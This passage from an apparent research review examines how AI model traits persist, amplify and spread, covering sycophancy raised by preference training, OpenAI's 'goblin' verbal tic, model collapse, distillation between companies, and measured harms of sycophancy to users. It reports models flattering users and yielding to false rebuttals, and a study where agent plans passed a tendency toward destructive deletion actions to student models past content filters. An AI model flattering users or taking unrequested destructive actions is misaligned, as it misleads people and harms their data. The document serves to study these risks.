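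Reversing the labels, so that the small Qwen model's answers became the preferred ones, almost eliminated sycophantic agreement. But it also reduced the student's accuracy on the full MMLU test from 56% to 39%, partly because the student often ran out of space before naming an answer. Deliberately training on worse answers is therefore not a practical remedy.

The contrast between preferred and rejected answers increased sycophancy more than the preferred answers alone did. Plain fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the full dataset raised sycophancy only to 21.3%, less than half the increase from preference optimisation. Six other training methods that use both good and bad examples raised it at least as much as direct preference optimisation did.

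### Why filtering did not help

Blank and colleagues found almost no pairs that reward giving way, which a developer would look for in order to remove the cause. Only 4% of the dataset was multi-turn conversations. A user corrected a fact in just 11 examples, and none of these showed sycophantic agreement.

They also had Claude Sonnet 5 judge how far each answer endorsed the user's views. It found agreement in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time, so on the surface the data trained the model to correct users.

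Subtler filters did no better. One method compares the model's activations before and after preference optimisation, then ranks the training pairs by how closely they match the change. In earlier work on a different unwanted behaviour, removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced that behaviour by 63%. Here, removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy. Another method selected the 25,000 pairs predicted to increase sycophancy most, but training on them produced a score less than three points higher than training on 25,000 random pairs.

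The signal seems to be spread thinly over the dataset. Sycophancy in students trained on random samples of the Qwen pairs rose steadily with sample size, from 14% with 10,000 pairs to 31% with 75,000. Olmo's developers could therefore have thrown away over 70% of their preference data without reducing the problem.

Changing the teachers works better than cleaning their answers. Tülu 3, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute, was trained on pairs of answers from a varied pool of models, with a GPT model as the judge. Its sycophancy fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during preference optimisation. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy rose to 27.0%. They recommend using teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, or a large pool of teachers.

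All the student models in the study had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all the evidence comes from one kind of factual question. But the data came from a real training pipeline, which makes the result more relevant to commercial practice than results from a teacher model told to love owls.

### Whether preference training is the main source

Yang, Zehr and colleagues seem to contradict this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026). They followed sycophancy through every stage of training in three open models, including Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3, and argue that most of it is already present before preference optimisation.

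They used three tests. In one, which most resembled Blank and colleagues' test, a model answered mathematical and medical questions and then faced increasingly forceful rebuttals. In another, users described their background and beliefs and asked which of two opinions the model supported. In the third, the model responded to requests for personal advice, and they counted, for example, how often it validated the user's feelings or accepted a questionable premise. The table gives the scores before and after preference optimisation.

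| Test | SmolLM3 3B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way to rebuttals | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Shares the user's opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Social sycophancy | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Scores rose in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average.

In both studies, Olmo 3 became more likely to give way to pushback and Tülu 3 became less likely. The sizes of the changes differed, most likely because the studies used different tests. The rebuttals included justifications and citations, and Olmo 3 already gave way to them about 60% of the time, which left less room for an increase. Blank and colleagues had found the same problem with challenges that named a wrong answer.

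Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's activations that corresponded to sycophancy and measured how strongly the training examples from each stage activated it. Compared with the fine-tuning data, the preference data scored higher for Olmo 3, about the same for SmolLM3, and lower for Tülu 3 when measured with the final model. The fine-tuning data also had between 7 and 43 times as many examples, and it included the four most sycophantic datasets in each model family.

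This is good evidence against blaming preference data for all sycophancy. It is weaker evidence against the mechanism that Blank and colleagues propose, which depends on the difference in sycophancy between preferred and rejected answers and hardly at all on the data's average. Yang and colleagues found that the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families.

They also acknowledge that commercial models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and that those models had already been through their own preference training. A trait that preference training strengthened at one company could therefore enter another company's model through fine-tuning and look like an effect of fine-tuning alone.

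### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit of using the word "goblin" over several releases. This habit is easier to measure than sycophancy because the word is easy to count, while sycophancy can be hard to separate from politeness or legitimate doubt.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The company began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, an amplification factor of 2.75 against the previous release. Use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. Neither word was yet common enough to seem alarming.

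A bigger increase followed with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI noticed that the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which had a system prompt calling for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so mentions per response were

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

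times as frequent with Nerdy as without it.

The system prompt explained some of this, but the repeated increases suggested that training contributed too. OpenAI's staff compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality unintentionally gave higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin".

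Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could make this worse. Training rewards a playful style, and some playful answers contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers as fine-tuning data, which reinforces the tic further.

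OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to Codex, its coding tool.

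The evidence that the reward originally caused the habit is fairly strong, because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks and tracked the habit during training. The later steps of the loop are less certain. The goblins in the fine-tuning data show that the habit could have passed that way, but OpenAI does not report testing this by training GPT-5.5 without those examples. Still, the case shows that removing a trait's original source may not eliminate the trait once it appears in model-written data.

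### Model collapse

Researchers were already studying model collapse, a loss of quality and variety that occurs when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. The best-known early result appeared in *Nature* in July 2024. Yarin Gal, a co-author, told the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* that a model produces a finite amount of text, so some rare expressions and facts never appear in it. The next model cannot learn what is missing, and its own output omits a little more.

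A rare word can disappear in a single generation. Suppose one sentence in a thousand contains a certain unusual word. The chance that a sample of 1,000 sentences doesn't include the word is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. If the next model trains only on that sample, it cannot recover the word. The same risk applies to every other rare word in each generation.

In that experiment, new synthetic data replaced the old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models can avoid collapse when synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data, as *Technohybridism* (2026) notes. Sanmi Koyejo, who worked on that study, told *Communications of the ACM* that accumulation is closer to what happens on the web, where people add model-written text without deleting the human text.

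Whether mixing real and synthetic data prevents collapse is still unsettled. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which collapse persisted despite such a mixture, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, conclude that training only on synthetic data inevitably causes collapse, but that a mixture can be stable if the synthetic share stays below a task-dependent limit. They suggest a share of 30% to 50% for models that follow instructions and at most 10% for medical, legal or financial reasoning. These figures look more like rules of thumb than measured thresholds.

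Collapse and amplification can both make a model more repetitive, but collapse removes rare patterns and makes common ones more common, while amplification can make a rare trait common. "Goblin" is a rare word in ordinary writing, so collapse alone would tend to eliminate it, but it spread because a reward favoured it. A test for collapse, such as counting how many different phrases a model uses, could therefore miss a growing verbal tic.

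Xie and Hu similarly distinguish collapse from subliminal learning. A trait that passes subliminally may be harmless or even useful, whereas collapse always makes a model worse.

### Does copying weaken traits while selection strengthens them?

The goblin case and the sycophancy experiments suggest the hypothesis that a trait tends to weaken through copying, in which a model learns to reproduce another model's text, because each copy is imperfect. Under the same hypothesis, selection, in which training favours some answers over others, tends to strengthen the trait because it keeps pushing in the same direction.

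Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics of selection by a reward model. Suppose that a fraction *p* of a model's answers show a trait. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The trait's rate changes by

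*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>) ÷ *Z*,

where *m*<sub>1</sub> is the average weight of answers with the trait, *m*<sub>0</sub> is the average weight of answers without it, and *Z* is the average over all answers. The rate rises if *m*<sub>1</sub> is larger and falls if *m*<sub>0</sub> is larger. If the model almost always or almost never shows the trait, *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero and there is little for selection to work on.

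For example, suppose that 10% of a model's answers are sycophantic and that training gives each of them twice the weight of any other answer. After one round, the rate is 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 18%. If each round starts from the last model and applies the same preference, the rate rises to 31%, 47% and then 64%, so sycophantic answers are the majority after four rounds.

Real reward models favour sycophancy only on some questions. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the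 questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

The second half of the hypothesis should therefore be corrected to say that selection strengthens the traits it favours and weakens those it penalises. The fall in Tülu 3's sycophancy would fit this, but nobody has published how sycophantic the teachers in its preference data were.

The clearest evidence that repeated selection amplifies traits comes from Roe and colleagues' preference-optimisation runs, where traits often grew when each round continued from the previous round's model. Each round treated the latest model's answers as better than the original model's, and in some runs superstitious optimism and bliss became extreme. Restarting each round from the original model prevented this growth in all but one configuration, where it stopped after the second round.

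The model often remained usable as the trait grew stronger. With preference optimisation, its answers mostly stayed coherent, although the sentences became much shorter. When plain fine-tuning amplified superstitious optimism, however, the answers turned into strings of lucky emojis, which any developer would notice. The experiment didn't involve real users. The researchers assumed a constant preference for the newest model, but real users might well stop preferring a trait once it became extreme.

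Users might also get used to a trait as it grows stronger. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied a mathematical model in which users choose among a system's outputs, the system trains on their choices, and the users' tastes drift towards what it produces. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) had already shown that such curation raises the average reward and eliminates variation in reward. When tastes also drift, a type of output that starts with a large enough advantage eventually displaces all others, and which type does so can depend on the starting point.

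Mixing in enough fixed outside data prevents this takeover, according to Wei and colleagues, who also ran small experiments with image models and GPT-2. Suppose that, in the earlier example, half of each round's training data is original text with the trait at 10%, and half is the selected output. The rate then settles at 25%, because selection raises 25% to 40%, and averaging that with the original 10% gives 25%. The trait no longer takes over, but it is still two and a half times as common as it was in the original text.

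The evidence on copying is more mixed. The owl preference faded along chains of number lists, and most traits in Roe and colleagues' fine-tuning runs faded or stayed level. The few increases did not recur reliably. Roe and colleagues reran some of them ten times each with different random seeds. Superstitious optimism never grew again, but sycophancy grew in five of the ten runs. When they also retrained the first model in the chain, none of the increases recurred. They mention an earlier study in which political bias grew as GPT-2 trained repeatedly on its own political documents.

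The comparison model also matters, because the hypothesis is about loss relative to the teacher. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Olmo 3's social sycophancy rose from 53% to 84% during fine-tuning. Those figures compare the student with itself before fine-tuning, so they don't show whether it exceeded its teachers. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that a teacher's trait can become stronger in the student as the amount of data grows, but it compares that student with one whose teacher lacked the trait. The result may only mean that more data makes a better copy of the teacher.

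Blank and colleagues' fine-tuning result comes closer to a counterexample. A student trained only to copy the preferred answers gave way 21.3% of the time, compared with 13.6% for Qwen3-32B, which wrote about half of those answers. The other half came from a pool of models, some of which may have been much more sycophantic, so the student may not have exceeded its teachers' average.

Selection can also pass on a trait from outside the model, which makes the distinction less clear. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait hidden in a judging model can reach the student model through the judge's scores alone.

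None of these studies followed the same trait through several generations with copying alone, selection alone and the two combined. Such an experiment would need preferences from real users, a realistic mixture of old and new data, and the same test throughout. As a first step, Roe and colleagues suggest alternating preference optimisation with fine-tuning on a fixed, curated dataset to see whether the fine-tuning holds the trait back. The goblin loop would be the natural commercial case to study, but OpenAI would have to release how often the tic appeared at each training stage and what share of the fine-tuning data contained it.

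## Spread: how a trait reaches other developers' models

The Stockholm Convention covers only chemicals that travel far from where people release them, because a country can ban a chemical in its own factories but can't stop one that arrives on the wind. A developer has a similar problem with a trait that arrives in text from another company's model. The developer can't retrain that model and often doesn't know which model wrote the text.

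Distance between two models could mean that they belong to different companies, come from different model families, or do different jobs, as when a chatbot's habit turns up in an agent that manages files. Distance between companies is the closest match for the treaty's criterion, because the first developer can't correct a trait in another company's model. A screen would still need to record the model families, because they affect how easily a trait spreads between companies.

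Another Annex D criterion is whether a chemical that travels can pass into the environment where it arrives. Most of the D4 that reaches the Arctic stays in the air. Similarly, a model can read flattering text and imitate it until the conversation ends without any change to its parameters. To show that a trait has spread, a researcher would need to establish that the receiving model was trained on text from the first company's model and that it shows the trait more often than a similar model without that training.

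### Distillation between companies

A company can query a competitor's model through the ordinary paid service and train its own model on the answers. This is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents about the practice for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese.

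In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, alleged copying on a far larger scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used resellers that hide customers' locations. Three weeks later, OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

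China's Foreign Ministry called the advisory's claims unfounded (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Four of the six companies did not immediately respond to Chan's request for comment. The Commerce Ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. Writing for the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) objected that the agencies had given no evidence (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July the Commerce Ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models (CNA, 2026, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*). If so, traits could spread from Chinese models to American ones as well as the other way.

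Also in July, after a White House adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, a Moonshot employee pointed out that Fable 5 had come out only two weeks before Moonshot's Kimi K3. He joked that training a frontier model in that time would be a world record (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Two weeks is too short for pre-training but could be long enough for fine-tuning, so the dates don't rule out distillation.

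Some of the dates in the advisory are also hard to reconcile. The agencies place DeepSeek's campaign between late 2024 and mid-2025 and link it to the models R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and their list of source models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Later updates to V3 might explain this.

The two governments disagree about whether this is theft, but neither disputes that distillation between companies is widespread. It is less clear how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. One American official told Reuters that it was the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

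None of this evidence measures a trait. The agencies list skills that the companies allegedly wanted, such as reasoning, software engineering and creative writing. It is reasonable to infer that their models also picked up visible habits, especially in creative writing, where a model learns wording as well as content. The closest measurement is Dixit's experiment, in which Meta's Llama became more likely to leak confidential information after training on cleaned records from Google's Gemini. To measure this in a commercial model, a researcher would need to run the same test before and after it trained on another company's answers, but few companies release the earlier version.

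A trait could also return to the country it came from. DeepSeek R1 generated many of the answers that developers in Seattle used to fine-tune Olmo 3. If the agencies are right about R1, a trait of an American commercial model could have reached Olmo 3 through this Chinese model, and Olmo's developers would have had no record of its origin.

The agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is worth less. This might slow the copying of skills, but a student model can learn any consistent alteration. If its developer released the student's weights, the altered behaviour could spread to companies that had copied nothing. The American companies would also give altered answers to any customers they mistook for distillers.

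### Model-written text on the web

A company can train on text written by a competitor's model without querying that model. DeepSeek acknowledged in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that some of the web pages it had collected contained large numbers of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that its base model may have learned from them indirectly. It said this was unintentional. Deliberate distillation is therefore difficult to prove from a model's behaviour alone, since a model that sounds like ChatGPT may have been trained on ChatGPT's text from the web.

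Model-written text even gets into data that researchers pay people to produce. Scientific American's *AI-Generated Data Can Poison Future AI Models* describes an early study in which Swiss researchers hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. About a third of the summaries showed signs of ChatGPT, though there were only 46.

The best recent estimate of the total is the one by Visokay and colleagues, who put the share of web pages containing model-written or model-edited text at about 24% in August 2026. The share that carries a particular trait must be much smaller. Suppose that one company's models wrote a quarter of those pages and that 10% of their pages show the trait. The trait would then appear in

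0.24 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.006,

or 0.6% of all pages. That is not obviously too little to matter. Tice and colleagues changed how often their models chose misaligned actions with synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the training text. But they wrote those documents to be consistent and to match the test, while a web crawl mixes the trait with text that points the other way.

The calculation also suggests that traits shared by several companies' models spread more easily. If four companies' models all flatter their users, they all add flattering text to the pool of training data, whereas a habit found in only one company's models, such as mentioning goblins, is diluted by everyone else's text.

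Researchers have measured how much model-written text is on the web, but they have only inferred its effect on the traits of other companies' models. Scraped text did carry falsehoods from Claude 3 to an early Claude 4, though these were pieces of content rather than traits, and both models came from the same company.

### Low-background steel and text from before 2022

Nuclear tests, which began in July 1945, put radioactive particles into the atmosphere. Steelmaking uses a lot of air, so new steel became slightly radioactive, which is a problem for Geiger counters and sensitive medical instruments. For these, manufacturers turned to "low-background" steel made before the tests, much of it from sunken warships, including the German fleet scuttled in 1919.

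Landymore's *ChatGPT Has Already Polluted the Internet* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who compares this steel with text written before 2022. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Chiodo is fairly confident that earlier data contains little or no text from generative AI. His main concern is model collapse. He says nobody knows how serious collapse will be, but argues that if it is serious, cleaning the data afterwards will be extremely expensive and probably impossible.

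The computer scientist Ilia Shumailov, who studies model collapse, told Scientific American that old text is not a solution. There may be too little of it for ever larger models, and a model trained only on text from before 2022 would know nothing of later events or of how people write now.

Shumailov's objection to training a model only on an archive is persuasive, but a researcher could still train a small comparison model on one and measure how much more often a trait appears in a model trained on recent text. The trait's rate in the comparison model would be a fixed denominator for the amplification factor. Developers could also mix archived text into each training run to limit a trait, as the fixed outside data did in Wei and colleagues' model of changing tastes.

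Unlike steel from before 1945, which lacks the contaminant that matters, text from before 2022 already contains flattery and stories about murderous robots. An archive of that text can show which traits model-written text has added or strengthened, but training on it wouldn't produce a model free of bad habits.

The case for archiving old text is still strong, and it resembles the argument about persistence and reversibility. Radioactive fallout decays once weapons testing stops, but model-written pages stay online until somebody deletes them, and they make up a growing share of the web. Old text is cheap to store, and nobody can produce more of it later.

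### Agents that read one another's work

An agent often relies on text that other agents wrote, such as messages, records of earlier work or saved notes. This text can change what the agent does without changing its underlying model.

In Cloud and colleagues' owl experiment, the teacher's preference depended on its system prompt, while the student's was in its weights. A message from another agent works like the teacher's prompt and has no effect after the conversation ends. A saved note can influence every agent that opens it until somebody deletes it. Neither changes a model's weights unless a developer later trains on the text.

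Influence that ends with the conversation can still do harm. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) imagine an employee telling a company's support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. One component retrieves the employee's messages about deadlines, another classifies the situation as a mental health crisis, and a third writes a response on that assumption. The company ends up with a formal report about ordinary stress. This thought experiment provides no measured rates, but it shows why testers should examine the whole system as well as the model.

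Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied lasting influence. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response, such as removing a spam account. The resulting teacher model then wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks like generating a report. A filter removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "purge" or "wipe". The researchers trained a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans and gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, which it could handle by deleting or by a milder action like archiving.

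They also trained two control students, one from a teacher that had learned random harmless tasks and one from a teacher that had learned the same 150 tasks as the deleting teacher, but with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one. In a second test, the models could look into the situation before acting, and their commands ran in a simulated environment.

| Model | Destructive first action, written plan | Destructive first action, simulated environment | Something destroyed by the end |
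|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student, random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student, reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student, deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The first column overstates the transfer, because even the student of the harmless teacher became more destructive. Training on short plans had apparently taught it to act immediately. That effect nearly vanished when the models could investigate, but the student of the deleting teacher remained 20 percentage points above the reversible control. This difference is the best estimate of how much of the trait was passed on.

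The result varied a lot between runs. In the written-plan test, the three students of the deleting teacher chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials. They mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions on deleting. Their scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed close to the original model's, so an ordinary capability test would have missed the change.

Dang and colleagues wrote the tasks and produced the records themselves. A company that trained on its agents' real messages and notes might get the same effect, but that is an inference. Real records would cover a wider range of work and probably come from several models, most of them without a strong tendency to delete things.

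### What limits the spread

Subliminal learning usually works much better between models that share a base model. This should limit how many hidden traits pass from Claude or GPT to Chinese models that started from different parameters. Visible habits aren't limited in this way, because the student model can copy them from the text.

Dang and colleagues found mixed evidence of transfer between model families. After training on the Llama teacher's filtered plans, a Qwen model chose destructive actions first in 25.5% of trials, up from 16.2% before training, though the rate fell in one of the three runs. Training on harmless plans alone had raised Llama's rate by 15 points in the same test, so the 9-point rise in Qwen may have nothing to do with deletion.

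In a smaller test, the teacher habitually used one command to change file permissions. The Qwen student went from using that command first in 0% of tasks to 45%, and the Llama student went from 5% to 30%. By these figures, the trait passed between model families at least as easily as within one, but the test had only 20 tasks.

Filtering doesn't reliably stop a trait from passing to another model. Dang and colleagues added a second filter, a language model that checked each surviving plan for any hint of destruction. It removed one plan out of 1,200, and the trait passed just as strongly. They suspect that filtering might even help carry the trait. The deleting teacher's plans failed the first filter far more often on some tasks than on others, so the mix of tasks that remained could contain information about the teacher, even if every remaining plan was harmless. This can't fully explain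 the result, because larger models passed on the trait when the filter had removed little.

Further training is probably a better safeguard. Developers put a model through several more training stages after it learns from another company's text, and one of the impermanence models lost most of its trained behaviour after fine-tuning on ordinary questions. But Olmo 3 became more sycophantic during a later stage, so further training can also strengthen a trait that an earlier stage introduced.

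How much protection different base models provide depends on how many there are. Neumann and Singh describe large general-purpose models as shared components of many AI services. A product built on such a model starts with that model's traits, even without distillation. Products with the same base can also learn hidden traits more easily from one another's text.

A simple calculation shows how concentration matters. If developers chose teachers at random, the chance that a teacher and student had the same base would be

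*p*<sub>1</sub>² + *p*<sub>2</sub>² + … + *p*<sub>*n*</sub>²,

where each *p* is the share of products built on one of *n* base models. With ten equally popular bases, the chance is 10%. If half of all products used one base and five others had 10% each, it would be 30%. Real developers don't choose at random. Those who want the strongest teacher may go to a closed model with a different base, while those who want a cheap one may use a larger model from the same open family.

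The actual shares matter more than the formula, and a regulator would have to collect them. The protection is probably weakest among products built on popular open-weight models such as Qwen, because many developers fine-tune the same weights and can publish the resulting models for others to use as teachers.

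## Harm: which lasting traits deserve concern

A trait can last for ten model generations and spread to every company's models without harming anyone, so a regulator also needs something like the toxicity criterion in chemical law. REACH's criterion for aquatic life specifies an effect on living things, a long-term laboratory test, and a concentration of 0.01 milligrams per litre. The claim that sycophancy is harmful is too vague to serve as a criterion until someone specifies what sycophancy does to people, how to measure that effect, and how much sycophancy causes it.

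Sycophancy is a good test case because researchers have run several large experiments on its effects and OpenAI once withdrew a model over it.

### The Red Book's four stages

The Red Book, the 1983 National Research Council report that separated measuring a risk from deciding what to do about it, also gave regulators a standard procedure for the measuring. It dealt mainly with chemicals that may cause cancer. The chapter that defines the procedure, the National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, has four stages:

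1. Hazard identification establishes whether a substance can cause a health problem at all.
2. Dose-response assessment works out how the frequency of the problem changes with the dose.
3. Exposure assessment estimates how many people encounter the substance, how much of it, and for how long.
4. Risk characterisation combines the second and third stages to estimate how many people the substance will harm, and how uncertain that estimate is.

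The second stage causes the most trouble, because toxicologists have to extrapolate to low doses from the high doses they give animals. The largest study at the time used 24,000 animals, and even that could only find the dose that raised the tumour rate by 1%. Regulators often worry about risks as small as 1 in 100,000. Several curves can fit the same measurements equally well but lead to very different estimates of the risk at low doses.

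According to the National Academies' *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), the harm a chemical does depends on the magnitude, duration and timing of the dose. A trait can have a dose in roughly the same sense. For sycophancy, magnitude could be the share of answers that are sycophantic, or how strongly they flatter. Duration is how long someone has used the model, and timing might matter if the person is a teenager or in a crisis. The number of users belongs to the third stage, exposure, because it isn't part of any one person's dose.

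### What sycophancy does to people's judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of a hazard. The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models still took the poster's side 51% of the time.

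Three experiments then measured the effect on people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model over eight turns. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how average ratings after sycophantic replies differed from those after critical ones.

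| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these effects. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

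These are large effects for a single conversation, but they are differences between a model that approves and one that disapproves. The experiments had no neutral model and no group without AI, so they can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies and found that people often read them as approval. In the live experiment, nobody could check who had been in the right either.

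The effects are weaker when a sycophantic model is compared with a neutral one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,099 people discuss conflicts with one or the other. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic model did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral model. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, so both results can be right.

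The most serious challenge comes from an experiment that included a group that used no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing money, forecasting share prices and deciding how much to give to a stranger. Participants first stated which way they leaned. They then chatted with an ordinary model or one prompted to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chat. If sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favour, those who lean opposite ways should end up further apart.

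The ordinary model was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet it narrowed the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen. People who used the model were also somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learn something from the model's arguments and, on average, allow for its bias. That may work less well for quarrels, because a model can give an investor new information but has only one side's account of a quarrel.

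Their experiment also shows why a harm test, like the amplification factor, needs a stated comparison. The more sycophantic model narrowed the gap less than the ordinary one did. So a sycophantic model can improve people's decisions compared with using no AI, but improve them less than it would without the sycophancy. A screen for traits should compare the model with and without the trait, because a developer can change the trait and keep the model.

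### More sycophancy, or more weeks of it

Conlon and Schwardmann's three groups, who used no AI, an ordinary model or a more sycophantic one, give a rough dose-response relationship for sycophancy. The ordinary model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and the more sycophantic one 59 points. Doubling the dose weakened the benefit, but even then people did not end up significantly further apart than those who had used no AI. The lower dose is realistic, because the ordinary model was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models on the same opening messages. AI researchers can usually test a trait at the level people encounter, whereas toxicologists usually have to extrapolate from much higher doses.

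Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used system prompts to set GPT-5.4-mini to four levels of sycophancy, from objective to extremely sycophantic. When a simulated user kept disputing the model's answers, the objective version was right 82% of the time, the unmodified model 60%, and the most sycophantic version 9%. But the level of sycophancy made no significant difference to how often 200 people changed their opinions when discussing policy questions with the model, or to the quality of emails that another 198 people wrote with its feedback. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the large gap in accuracy under pressure produced no visible difference in those outcomes, so a high score on a sycophancy test is not in itself evidence of harm.

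The main evidence on duration is a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. Its 1,364 participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or used no model. People in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real social lives than those in the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They were also almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the model as to friends and family. But they spent as much time with other people as before and were no less intellectually humble. The researchers had preregistered satisfaction only as an exploratory measure, so the small difference in satisfaction needs to be replicated.

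*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured a dose-response curve for a related trait, the tendency to act like a friend. The researchers added a steering vector to Llama 3.1 70B at five strengths, from cold and formal to very warm. More than 2,000 British adults then talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. People who had the warmer versions reported 6 points more sadness on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, with no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health.

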